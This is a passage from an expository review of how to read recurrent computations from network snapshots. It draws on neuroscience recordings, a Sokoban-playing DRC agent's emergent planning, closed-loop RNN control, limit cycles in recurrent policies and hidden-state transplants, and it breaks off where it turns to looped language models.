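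Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to prefrontal recordings and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. The cue either changes the recurrent dynamics or leaves them the same and slightly changes the inputs. Both are also possible in the toy version above. With the cue for colour, the effect of the pulse (1, 1) on s can die away because the cue reverses the effect of w on s, or because the cue leaves that effect unchanged but makes the pulse arrive as (1, −1). In both cases, s goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and on towards 0, so recordings of s alone can't distinguish them.

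*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports the same limitation for its own experimental data, and suggests that recording many neurons at once could help. Another approach uses the random differences between repeated trials. Suppose two systems have the same average activity, which rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. System A keeps its whole state at every step and receives an input of 1 each time. System B keeps only half its state and receives inputs of 1, 1.5 and 2. If a random fluctuation adds 0.8 at the first step, the extra activity stays at 0.8 in A but falls to 0.4 and then 0.2 in B.

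Neuroscientists can therefore subtract the average trajectory from each trial and measure how the remaining deviations change from one step to the next. The subtraction removes input that is the same on every trial, and the random fluctuations that remain act as small natural interventions. Researchers applied this residual analysis to monkeys' prefrontal cortex during a similar decision task and found that the recurrent dynamics changed over time but were always stable. The activity rotated strongly during eye movements, and inputs from other areas, rather than local feedback, appeared to drive this rotation.

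The method assumes that random input at one step doesn't predict random input at the next. If it does, the input's persistence looks like recurrence. For example, an area with no feedback might receive noise that keeps 80% of its value from step to step. Deviations in the area's activity then also keep 80% of their value, so the estimated eigenvalue is 0.8 when the true one is 0. Measurement error has the opposite effect. An error in one reading doesn't carry over to the next, so deviations seem to fade faster than they do. Researchers can reduce this bias by first using earlier readings to estimate the current deviation.

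In an artificial network, researchers can usually avoid these assumptions. They can save the full state, change it slightly, and run the network again with the same inputs and random numbers. Any difference that follows is due to the network's own feedback. They can also keep the state and change the input, or compute the Jacobians J and J_in directly from the weights.

Whether activity counts as feedback or input depends on where researchers draw the system's boundary. If they study a single block of a larger network, activity that leaves the block and returns through other layers counts as input. They can cut this loop by replaying the block's recorded input, or keep it by letting the other layers respond. Comparing the two runs measures how much of an intervention's effect depends on feedback from outside the block.

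## Can snapshots show a plan that a recurrent agent is forming?

Most of the recurrent networks described so far stored a number, a few bits or a choice between two options. A plan is more complex, because it covers many future moves and can change while the network is still computing it. Researchers have read detailed plans, many moves ahead, from the activations of a small recurrent agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They have also followed these plans over time and analysed the weights that produce them, so we can compare what we learn from each kind of evidence.

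### Sokoban and the DRC agent

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls, floor squares, boxes and targets. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to push every box onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used to train the agent have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8×8 squares.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's design, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. They trained it with model-free reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards alone, without a built-in simulator of the game or method of searching through possible moves. DRC agents still rivalled agents that had a planner, and solved more levels when they had extra time before the first move. This looks like planning, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning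 in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour.

The DRC(3,3) version has three recurrent layers and runs all of them three times before each move. The output of the top layer goes into the bottom layer on the next pass, and the state carries over from one move to the next. Each layer's hidden state is a stack of 32 grids, called channels, with one number per board square in each grid. Each layer also has a cell state of the same size.

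The layers are convolutional. They compute the new value at each square from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small table of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. Each operation therefore spreads information by one square, although a separate connection sends a summary of the whole board to every square.

This layout makes the agent unusually easy to study. A complete snapshot on a 10×10 board (including the outer walls) has only 3 × 64 × 100 = 19,200 numbers, and researchers know which square each number belongs to.

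### A plan read one square at a time

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a position only after the game had ended. Their smallest probe mapped the 32 cell-state values that one layer holds for one square to one of five answers, so it had 32 × 5 = 160 parameters.

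Most squares never hold a box, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases of a class and raises few false alarms. In the second layer, the one-square probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions in which the agent might push a box. A baseline probe given only the contents of the same square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

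This baseline is weak because one square of the board contains almost no information about routes. When both probes received a 3×3 patch, the baseline rose to between 0.40 and 0.42, while the probe on activations reached 0.93 to 0.94. The extra squares improved the baseline much more than the probe on activations, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square. The agent's own path was somewhat harder to read, with one-square scores of 0.80 to 0.84 in the third layer.

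Bush and colleagues also trained larger probes, with 10,240 parameters and access to a layer's whole cell state, to predict which move the agent would make one to ten moves later. These were only modestly better than probes trained on the board. The plan is therefore more like a map of arrows than a list of moves. A researcher who had looked only for a list of moves would have found little of the plan in the snapshot.

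### Editing the plan

A network may not use the information that a probe can decode from it, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short path or route.

Adding a linear probe's weights for one answer to the activations makes that answer more likely. At every move, the researchers added the weights for "never" at squares along the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had taken it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

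| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random vectors | Box route, probe weights | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent uses the information that the probes decode. One-square probes decoded box routes most accurately from layer 2, but edits to those routes worked best in layer 3.

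The edits could also replace thinking time. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved none of these levels when it had to move at once, but most when it could first wait for a few moves. Adding a suitable arrow at the corridor's entrance let it solve many of the levels without waiting, although the success rate depended on the layer and the strength of the edit.

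All these levels were simple and designed for the experiment. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on another DRC(3,3) agent, which they had trained for eight times as many moves. They edited its plan at many points in difficult levels from a standard collection. Edits based on their probe for box directions changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases on average. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. For edits based on the probe for the agent's own direction, the corresponding rates were 7.1% and 20.7%.

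Feedback may explain part of the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square of the box or agent, so the rest of the state still contained the old plan. When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. Later passes can undo an edit, so a failed edit is weak evidence that the agent doesn't use the information.

### Plans that change between passes

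To see how a plan develops, Bush and colleagues decoded it after every pass and drew it as arrows on the board. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few passes, the arrows changed to a longer route that avoided the problem. In another level, the arrows pointed two boxes to the same target for three passes, and then pointed one of them to a free target.

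Bush and colleagues chose these examples from levels they had designed, so we can't infer from them how often such revisions happen. They also made the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra passes. On average, the plan decoded from each layer became a better prediction of what the agent later did.

Another test varied how far ahead the agent had to plan. Each level had a box next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target sealed the corridor. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting, but with 14 squares it needed to wait three moves. In the decoded plans, a path grew backward from the far end of the corridor, and the planned first push changed once the path reached the entrance. We would expect this if each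 pass can extend a plan by only a limited distance.

The agent sometimes gains this time on its own by walking in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that it often does this at the start of a level, without touching a box, even though every move slightly reduces its reward. The decoded plan had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at the same point in other games. During circles, the plan grew by 2.03 squares per move, compared with 1.37 otherwise.

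A poor plan has more room to improve, so the faster growth alone doesn't prove that the circles are useful. Other experiments give better evidence. Making the agent stand still for six moves at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with standing still for the same number of moves, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore mostly give the agent extra passes.

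This behaviour was hard to detect from a single snapshot. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was walking in a circle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The circle is obvious from the agent's positions over several moves, and researchers can see the value of the extra passes only by comparing the agent's plans before and after the circle.

### Channels that need no probe

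Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, re-examined the agent from the 2024 study and found that they could read its plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by eye. In many of them, which they called path channels, a strong activation at a square meant that the agent would push a box, or move, in one particular direction from there.

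They counted 59 path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent's own movement, and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight represent the agent's next move, eight mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that every interpretable feature from their sparse autoencoders was already present in a single channel, usually at least as clearly.

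Some path channels also roughly encode when a move will happen. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The timing matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the agent will push the first right and the second down. At first, "right" is active in a short-term channel and suppresses "down" in the other short-term channels, while a long-term channel stores "down" for later. After the first push, the suppression ends and "down" appears in a short-term channel. A snapshot of only the short-term channels, taken before the first push, would not show the second.

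To test whether the agent relies on path channels for memory, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over from earlier, but let the network recompute its value from the current board. The channel could then still take part in the current computation but could not store a plan for later. They measured how much the share of solved levels fell:

| Channels without memory | Fall in solve rate |
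|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row controls for the number of channels erased, since erasing more channels could do more damage whatever they contain. With equal numbers erased, losing path channels was still about four times as harmful as losing other channels. The other channels also contribute something, so the labels do not divide the channels perfectly.

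The researchers then changed channel values directly, to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They compared the results with the best-case probe scores from 2024, and likewise counted a success if any alternative action worked:

| What the researchers edited | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
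| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The first row is the least informative about planning, because those channels represent a decision the network has already made. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that editing through a probe is less effective because probes pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap for the agent's own movements is large enough to support this conclusion, but the gap for boxes is less than four percentage points, and the error margins overlap.

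### How the weights build a route

Since each path channel stands for a direction, the kernels that connect the channels are readable too. Taufeeque and colleagues used them to work out how the network constructs a plan:

- **Starting:** The first layers detect boxes and targets and activate path channels next to them.
- **Extending:** In a channel for "right", a forward kernel activates a square if the square to its left is active, and a backward kernel does so if the square to its right is active. Routes therefore grow forward from boxes and backward from targets.
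- **Turning:** Other kernels carry activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker, so a route normally continues straight ahead until something stops it.
- **Stopping:** Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative values, which keep a route from running through them.
- **Pruning:** The extension kernels also spread negative values. If a route ends at a wall, the negative value moves back along the route and erases it.
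- **Choosing:** Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so only one direction stays active.

A level on a 20×20 board shows how pruning works. The network extended a route backward from the target until it reached a junction, where the route could go straight or turn. The kernels for going straight were stronger, so the route continued straight, met a wall, turned, and met another wall. The negative value there spread back along the route and weakened the activation at the junction. Turning at the junction then became the stronger option, and the new route connected with the one growing from the box.

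When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the dead end remained and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a route had lost more than half its activation next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. Competition between directions also produces negative values in the short-term channels, so pruning is probably only one reason routes disappear there.

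Knowing how routes grow also helped to repair a failure. The agent solved this level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40, because the activation faded after 10 to 15 squares. As a toy example, suppose each extension multiplies the activation by 0.9. After 15 squares, 21% is left, and after 30 squares only 4%. If we make the kernels 1.2 times as strong, the factor becomes 1.08 and the activation no longer fades. (In the real network, an upper limit on each value prevents unlimited growth.)

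Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the agent's recurrent kernels in this way, and it solved the 40×40 level without retraining. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and failure with 1.4. In the failed run, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer backtrack, which would make sense if a route that is too strong is hard to prune.

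The repair is good evidence that fading caused the failure. It is weaker evidence that the list above is the whole procedure, because strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well than strengthening all the recurrent kernels. The description is also based on averages of the kernels. Many individual kernels match the ideal pattern, but most are shifted or include an extra square or two.

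### A level with two equal routes

Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a level that has one box, one target and two equally good routes. In a simplified version, the box is in the top-left square of a 3×3 area and the target is in the bottom-right, with enough floor around them for the agent to get behind the box.

1. The first layers activate both "right" and "down" at the box. They also activate the two squares from which one push would reach the target: "right" on the square to its left, and "down" on the square above it.
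2. The forward kernels extend the routes from the box, adding "right" in the middle of the top row and "down" in the middle of the left column. The backward kernels extend the routes from the target, adding "right" in the bottom-left corner and "down" in the top-right corner.
3. The pieces now meet at these two corners, where the turning kernels strengthen the connection. The map contains two complete routes, right-then-down and down-then-right.
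4. At the box's square, "right" and "down" suppress each other until one of them wins.

We can follow the last step with made-up numbers. Each direction starts at 0.6. On every pass, "down" becomes 1.5 times its value minus half of "right", and "right" becomes 1.4 times its value minus half of "down". Values stay between 0 and 1.

| Pass | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
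| 2 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two directions start equal, and "down" wins only because it reinforces itself slightly more. Swapping the factors 1.5 and 1.4 would make "right" win from the same starting values. A probe trained on many such ties could learn that they end in "down", but the reason they do is in the weights.

The real network has the same bias, since its "down" channels reinforce themselves more strongly than its "right" channels. Both routes were visible by the second pass, and the network had settled on one by the sixth. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

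### Snapshots, sequences and weights

A single snapshot showed where the agent currently intended to push each box, but not whether that plan depended on recurrence. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no recurrence and computes everything afresh at each move. A probe on its activations predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, compared with 86.4% for the DRC agent. The tests used levels of different difficulty, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but probes could clearly read a plan in both networks. However, the DRC agent's plan improved during the first moves, while the ResNet's improved only from layer to layer within a single move.

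Sequences of snapshots showed that routes grow from both ends and that the agent abandons some of them, but not why a particular route disappeared. It might have ended at a wall or been displaced by a stronger route, and both would look like fading arrows. The researchers could distinguish these causes because they had found the kernels responsible and could disable them, or reverse the negative values, one at a time.

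The weights also explained the agent's usual preference for the shorter of two routes, which the snapshots seemed to show. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that path channels represent length. They suspected that the agent chooses shorter routes because it finishes building them first, since each operation extends a route by only one square. To test this, they started the agent with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each lacking its last two squares. The agent chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, it chose the shorter one.

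The agent therefore prefers short routes mostly because of timing. No quantity in a snapshot corresponds to this preference, and a probe that accurately predicted the chosen route would not have shown that the agent would take a longer route if that route had a head start.

### Does the agent compare plans?

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. There is good evidence that their agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples in which the decoded plan started out badly and then changed.

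In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stricter kind of search, in which a system generates several plans, predicts the outcome of each and selects the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this. Using a probe on a whole layer, they could read the agent's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly, but they found no separate value for each competing plan. The number of waiting moves a level required also didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

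The 2025 analysis partly changes this account. Two complete routes can be active at once, and the network has a mechanism for choosing between them. Taufeeque and colleagues now liken a route's strength to a value, because targets strengthen routes and obstacles weaken them. They also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety research for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

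The kernels make the network reject impossible routes, which is a form of evaluation. But the paper's own experiment with the unfinished routes is evidence against the agent comparing outcomes. Every move reduces the agent's reward, so an agent that compared expected rewards should have preferred the 7-square route to the 13-square one. Whether the agent counts as a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on whether the term requires comparing expected results or only a process that reliably finds workable routes.

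### How far the result extends

Similar results appeared in other training runs and architectures. Taufeeque and colleagues found short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels in four more DRC(3,3) agents that started from different random weights, and found competition between directions in most of them. Bush and colleagues could also read and edit plans in a DRC agent with one layer and nine passes, another with nine layers and one pass, and a ResNet.

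However, all these agents played on a grid and processed it with convolutions that preserve each square's position. So the researchers could guess where the plan for a square would be and what form it would take. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, which is also played on a grid. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an environment without such a structure, and note that a probe there would have to search all of a layer's activations.

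Even for this agent, the explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the positions of objects on the board and the agent's later moves. The predictions correlated with the real values at 0.66 on average for box channels and 0.51 for agent channels. Without the later moves, the correlations were only 0.21 and 0.13, so the channels carry information about future moves, but the labels leave much of their activity unexplained. The analysis also doesn't explain how the agent decides to leave one box halfway and work on another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the agent chooses, even when the new plan is no better.

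## Is the network's state enough when the loop runs through the environment?

The Sokoban agent sees the whole board before every move, and the board changes only when the agent acts. Many agents see much less. Two situations can look identical to such an agent and leave it in the same hidden state, yet lead to different results when it takes the same action.

Predicting what happens next therefore requires both the environment's state s and the network's hidden state h. In the agent loop, h changes with what the agent observes of s, and s changes with the network's action. Without randomness, the joint state (s, h) determines the future of both. Hurley's loops through the body and the world have this form. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer, in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, likewise argues that the proper unit of analysis for behaviour is the whole brain-body-environment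 system, not the brain alone.

### A stable network in an unstable loop

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained recurrent networks to push an object along a line until it rests at position 0. The network observes the object's position p but not its velocity v. With u for the push:

- p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)
- v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

Early in training, the networks learned to push the object toward position 0, for example with u = −0.04p, where p is the object's position. They barely used recurrence, so the hidden state contained little more than the current position. If an object is at position 1, the hidden state is the same whether its velocity is 0.5 or −0.5, but the next position is 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

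Analysing the network alone would also give the wrong idea of its stability. Without recurrence, a disturbance to the hidden state is gone after one step, but by then it has changed the push, and therefore the object's movement and the network's later inputs. The eigenvalues of the joint system are 1 ± 0.2i, with a magnitude of about 1.02, so the object swings back and forth across 0 and its swings grow to 2.7 times their original size over 50 steps, the length of a training episode.

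A push that also depends on velocity can stop this. With u = −0.04p − 0.3v, the eigenvalues' magnitude falls to 0.86 and the swings die out. The network has to infer the velocity from successive positions, which requires memory. In Ger and Barak's experiments, progress stalled while the recurrent weights developed this ability, and resumed when the joint system's largest eigenvalues fell below 1 in magnitude. Their exact theory assumes a linear network with simplified weights, but nonlinear networks went through similar stages.

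They also trained identical networks to imitate a fully trained one on random inputs, which the networks' outputs could not affect. The imitation error fell only about tenfold, while the error on the real task fell about ten-thousandfold, after a sharp temporary rise. A test on fixed inputs can therefore miss most of what matters once the network controls its own inputs.

### Memory in the surroundings

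The environment can also store information so that the network doesn't have to. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that some other observation came earlier. If a reader marks her place by folding the corner of a page, the folded corner is an artifact, because she must have seen the page unfolded before. Martin and colleagues prove that if a history contains an artifact, we can drop at least one observation from that history without losing information about the next observation.

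In one set of experiments, agents searched for a goal on a 13×13 grid and saw only the 3×3 cells around them. A linear agent with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path. But the path also shows the agent where to go, so this comparison doesn't separate memory from guidance. In a further experiment, the path formed during the interaction, more like a trail of breadcrumbs, and the results again gave evidence that agents needed less capacity. Capacity here means the number of learned weights, so the result does not directly measure how much a hidden state has to store.

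An agent that follows its own trail stores part of its memory in the environment, where a snapshot of the network can't record it. A tool-using language model does the same when it saves a note to a file.

### Closed loops in trained agents

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the joint state in agents that had learned to adapt to new levels. Some agents searched randomly generated 10×10 mazes and saw only the 3×3 area around them. Others played games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, and received the screen as an image.

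The researchers used two very different training methods. PPO adjusts the weights along an estimated gradient of the reward, while evolution strategies try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. The networks were simple RNNs, GRUs (recurrent networks with gates, like LSTMs) and Mamba.

Each agent played the same level several times in a row. After a successful episode, the environment returned to its starting state but the agent kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned. In the joint state, a reset makes s jump but leaves h unchanged.

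After a few episodes, the agents typically settled on one way of solving the level and repeated it. Their hidden states then followed closed loops in step with the episodes and returned to within about 0.00001 of their starting points. Li and colleagues found such loops with all three architectures and both training methods, and interpret them as limit cycles of the joint system.

A limit cycle of this kind should pull the system back after a small disturbance. To test this, they ran each agent twice, the second time with a tiny disturbance, and measured the distance δ between the two runs at every step. Their measure is the average logarithmic growth of this distance over K steps:

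λ = (1/K) Σ ln(δ(t+k+1) / δ(t+k)), summed from k = 0 to K − 1

Suppose the distance goes from 0.010 to 0.012, 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. The four logarithms are 0.18, −0.69, −0.69 and −1.10, which add up to −2.30, so λ is −0.58. On average, the distance shrinks to 56% of its size at each step. (The paper's formula divides by K − 1 although the sum has K terms. That would give −0.77 here, but the difference is negligible for the 1,000 steps that Li and colleagues used.)

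The trained agents' values of λ were concentrated below zero, while untrained networks had positive values, meaning that small differences grew. But λ doesn't show how a disturbance fades, because it depends only on the first and last distances; the others cancel out of the sum. Over 1,000 steps, a disturbance that shrinks to a millionth of its size within 20 steps and then stays there has the same λ, −0.014, as one that takes all 1,000 steps. A negative λ could also come from either a cycle or an attracting fixed point, so the evidence for limit cycles is the combination of negative values and closed loops.

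Larger disturbances to the hidden state also faded quickly in the mazes and most of the games, but they took much longer to fade in Bossfight and Bigfish. Both games contain opponents or prey that move in ways the agent doesn't fully control, so its observations are less repetitive.

### How repeated resets can create a cycle

Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the resets. An agent that returns to the same start and repeats its route receives the same sequence of observations in every episode. If the network's memory of its earlier state fades, this repeating input drives the hidden state into a cycle.

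A state made of a single number is enough to show the effect. Suppose the inputs to the earlier rule, h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + x(t), alternate between 1 and 0. Starting from 0, the state goes through 1, 0.5, 1.25, 0.63, 1.31 and 0.66, and approaches a cycle between 1.33 and 0.67. It approaches the same cycle when it starts from 8. Nobody trained this rule, and the alternation comes entirely from the input.

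Li and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the input repeats every T steps, and within some region each update shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor. Then all trajectories in that region converge to a single cycle that repeats every T steps.

When an agent repeats its route, a network whose memory fades in this way will almost inevitably develop a cycle in its hidden state. The cycles partly reflect the design of the test, which repeatedly returned each agent to the same start in the same level. The test didn't guarantee that the agents would find a route worth repeating or that disturbances would fade, and in untrained networks the disturbances grew.

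Li and colleagues also argue that resets are not sufficient, because the agent's actions have to produce the observations that keep the cycle going. They recorded the observations from one such loop and replayed them to a trained GRU from 100,000 random hidden states. Many runs settled into stable cycles, but in most of these the network's actions differed from the recorded ones. Li and colleagues call these cycles "ghost orbits", because in a live run those actions would have led to other observations and broken the cycle. Only a few small clusters of cycles produced the recorded actions.

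The ghost orbits show why an agent should not be studied only on recorded inputs, since a stable pattern found that way may be one the agent could never sustain. They also show that the network has several regions of the kind the theorem describes, each with its own cycle. Having several cycles is probably useful, because if every hidden state converged to the same cycle under the same observations, the network would eventually forget anything it could not observe again.

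The direct evidence that the theorem's condition holds is weaker. Li and colleagues computed eigenvalues at 50 points along one agent's loop and found that they all had negative real parts. But they used a continuous-time approximation without external input, and stability in continuous time doesn't guarantee stability in a network that updates in discrete steps. The measurements of λ are better evidence because they come from running the agents.

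All the tasks had episodes, and Li and colleagues suggest that agents in tasks without resets may rely on fixed points or chaotic attractors instead. The slow recovery in Bossfight and Bigfish is also what we would expect if repetitive observations normally maintain the cycle.

A network's activity can reveal a rhythm without revealing whether the network or its environment produces it. *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks* (Candadai and Izquierdo, 2020) compared two groups of 100 networks. Networks in the first group generated a rhythm that drove their environment, while those in the second were random networks that passively received the same rhythm. The activity of both groups contained similar amounts of information about the next signal from the environment. The researchers could identify the source only by tracing the information from the start of each run,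 because network and environment soon synchronised and became equally informative. Li and colleagues took their snapshots after the agents had settled, when the source is hardest to identify.

### Moving a hidden state into a new run

Whatever produces the cycles, does one state from a cycle contain what the agent has learned about its maze? Li and colleagues first looked for the parts of the hidden state that reflect the agent's route. They converted thousands of routes into maps with high values near the path, and averaged the hidden state over the cycle corresponding to each route. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find pairs of directions, one in the maps and one in the averaged states, along which the two correlate most strongly.

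The first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7. In a control with random states that produced the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the third pair. Averaging over a cycle discards the order of its states, so the cycle's location in state space alone carried much information about the route.

The researchers then took a hidden state from an agent that had settled on a good route and inserted it at the start of a new run. In two further conditions, they randomised some of its directions first. They did this only in mazes, with a GRU trained by evolution strategies:

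| Hidden state at the start | Typical time to settle on a good route |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
| Taken from a settled agent | About 50 steps |
| Same, but with all except the most correlated directions randomised | About 50 steps |
| Same, but with the most correlated directions randomised | About 250 steps |

A single snapshot can therefore carry knowledge of a task from one run to another, and the agent acts on it.

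The result doesn't support Li and colleagues' further claim that the less correlated directions are causally irrelevant. The randomised values may fade within a few steps, after which the network can compute suitable ones from its observations and the directions that were kept. The result shows only that these directions don't need to carry the knowledge into the new run, and the network may still use them later. None of the four conditions uses a settled state from a different maze. That control would distinguish knowledge of the particular route from a general switch out of exploration, although the correlations with the route favour the first explanation.

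In an earlier experiment, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) transplanted a network's state into a second network (*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*). They trained agents with LSTMs to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents could not see and knew only their own position and heading and the target's location. They reached the target in 95.1% of runs, with a path efficiency of 62.9%, where 100% means always taking the shortest path.

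Wijmans and colleagues then trained a second agent to repeat a first agent's journey, given the first agent's final memory. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, and it took shortcuts where the first had made detours. The memory was equally useful for the return journey.

The improvement of 22 points is larger than the effect of the memory itself, because the donated memory beat an empty one by only 13 points. Memories from an untrained network that had followed the same path were no better than empty ones, so the network had to learn how to store useful information.

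An agent's surroundings may affect how much its network stores. When Wijmans and colleagues searched for maps again, this time in agents with a depth camera, they found no convincing evidence of a detailed map in the agents' memory. They suspect that sight lets agents learn simpler strategies. This would fit Martin and colleagues' idea that an agent needs less memory when it can observe what it needs.

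Neither transplant shows how the loop produced the knowledge. In the mazes, the inserted state replaces about 200 steps of exploration, but it doesn't reveal which observations changed the hidden state, how the agent chose where to look, or what made it stop exploring. Two different searches could end in the same state. Li and colleagues leave the path from the initial state to the cycle for future work.

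### Two analyses of one small agent

Beer and Paul Williams showed in 2015 how to study both the information in a network's state and the process that uses it. They analysed a small simulated agent whose network they had produced with an evolutionary algorithm. Two objects fell towards the agent, one after the other. The agent had to catch the second object if it was smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise.

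Beer and Williams first measured mutual information, which is how much knowing a neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about something else, such as the size of an object. If four sizes are equally likely, a neuron that distinguishes all four carries 2 bits about size, and one that only separates the two larger from the two smaller carries 1 bit. They tracked these amounts over time and found where the network kept the first object's size after the object had gone, and when a neuron carried the most information about which object was larger.

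Mutual information, like a probe's accuracy, is measured across many trials. It also doesn't show that a network can do the task. Candadai and Izquierdo trained networks on a similar comparison task and found that random networks, which could not do the task, carried roughly as much information about the coming stimulus as the trained ones.

The second analysis explained how the agent's state turned into a decision. At each moment, Beer and Williams held the sensory input fixed and calculated the attractors the network would have under that input. Early in the second object's fall, the network had one attractor, and its state headed towards it in every trial. As the object came closer, two attractors replaced it, one for catching and one for avoiding, and the trajectories separated.

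A simple version is the rule h(t+1) = tanh(g h(t)), where the sensory input sets g. When g = 0.5, the only attractor is 0, and when g = 2, the rule is that of the earlier one-unit network, with attractors at 0.96 and −0.96. Suppose h is 0.1 in trials where the agent should catch the second object and −0.1 in trials where it should avoid it. While g is 0.5, the two values shrink towards 0, reaching about 0.012 and −0.012 after three steps. If g then rises to 2, they move apart to the two attractors.

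A probe that reads the sign of h could predict the decision at every step. But if g stayed at 0.5, the same h would lead to no decision. The environment changes g, and in the real agent that change also depends on the agent's own movements. According to *Counting with Cilia*, Beer and Williams concluded that the two analyses are different mathematical languages, suited to different properties of the same system.

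This agent's network stored the size of the first object, but other agents may rely more on their bodies. The abstract of Beer's talk *information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, reports that both largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies evolved for this task. An embodied agent might, for example, move further to one side after a larger object, storing the size in its position. Between the two objects, a probe on its neurons could then find no trace of the size, although the joint state would still contain it.

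## What do intermediate readings show in language models that repeat their layers?

In a looped language model, the whole loop from one pass to the next is inside the network, so researchers can record all of it. In the small agent that Beer and Williams analysed, part of the loop ran through a body and falling objects. Each pass of a looped language model also ends at the same layer, which makes its state easy to compare with the previous one. These models are therefore close to ideal for reading a recurrent computation from snapshots. They also matter for oversight, because their designers hope that the repeated passes will do some of the reasoning that other models write out in words.

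### Two ways to build the loop

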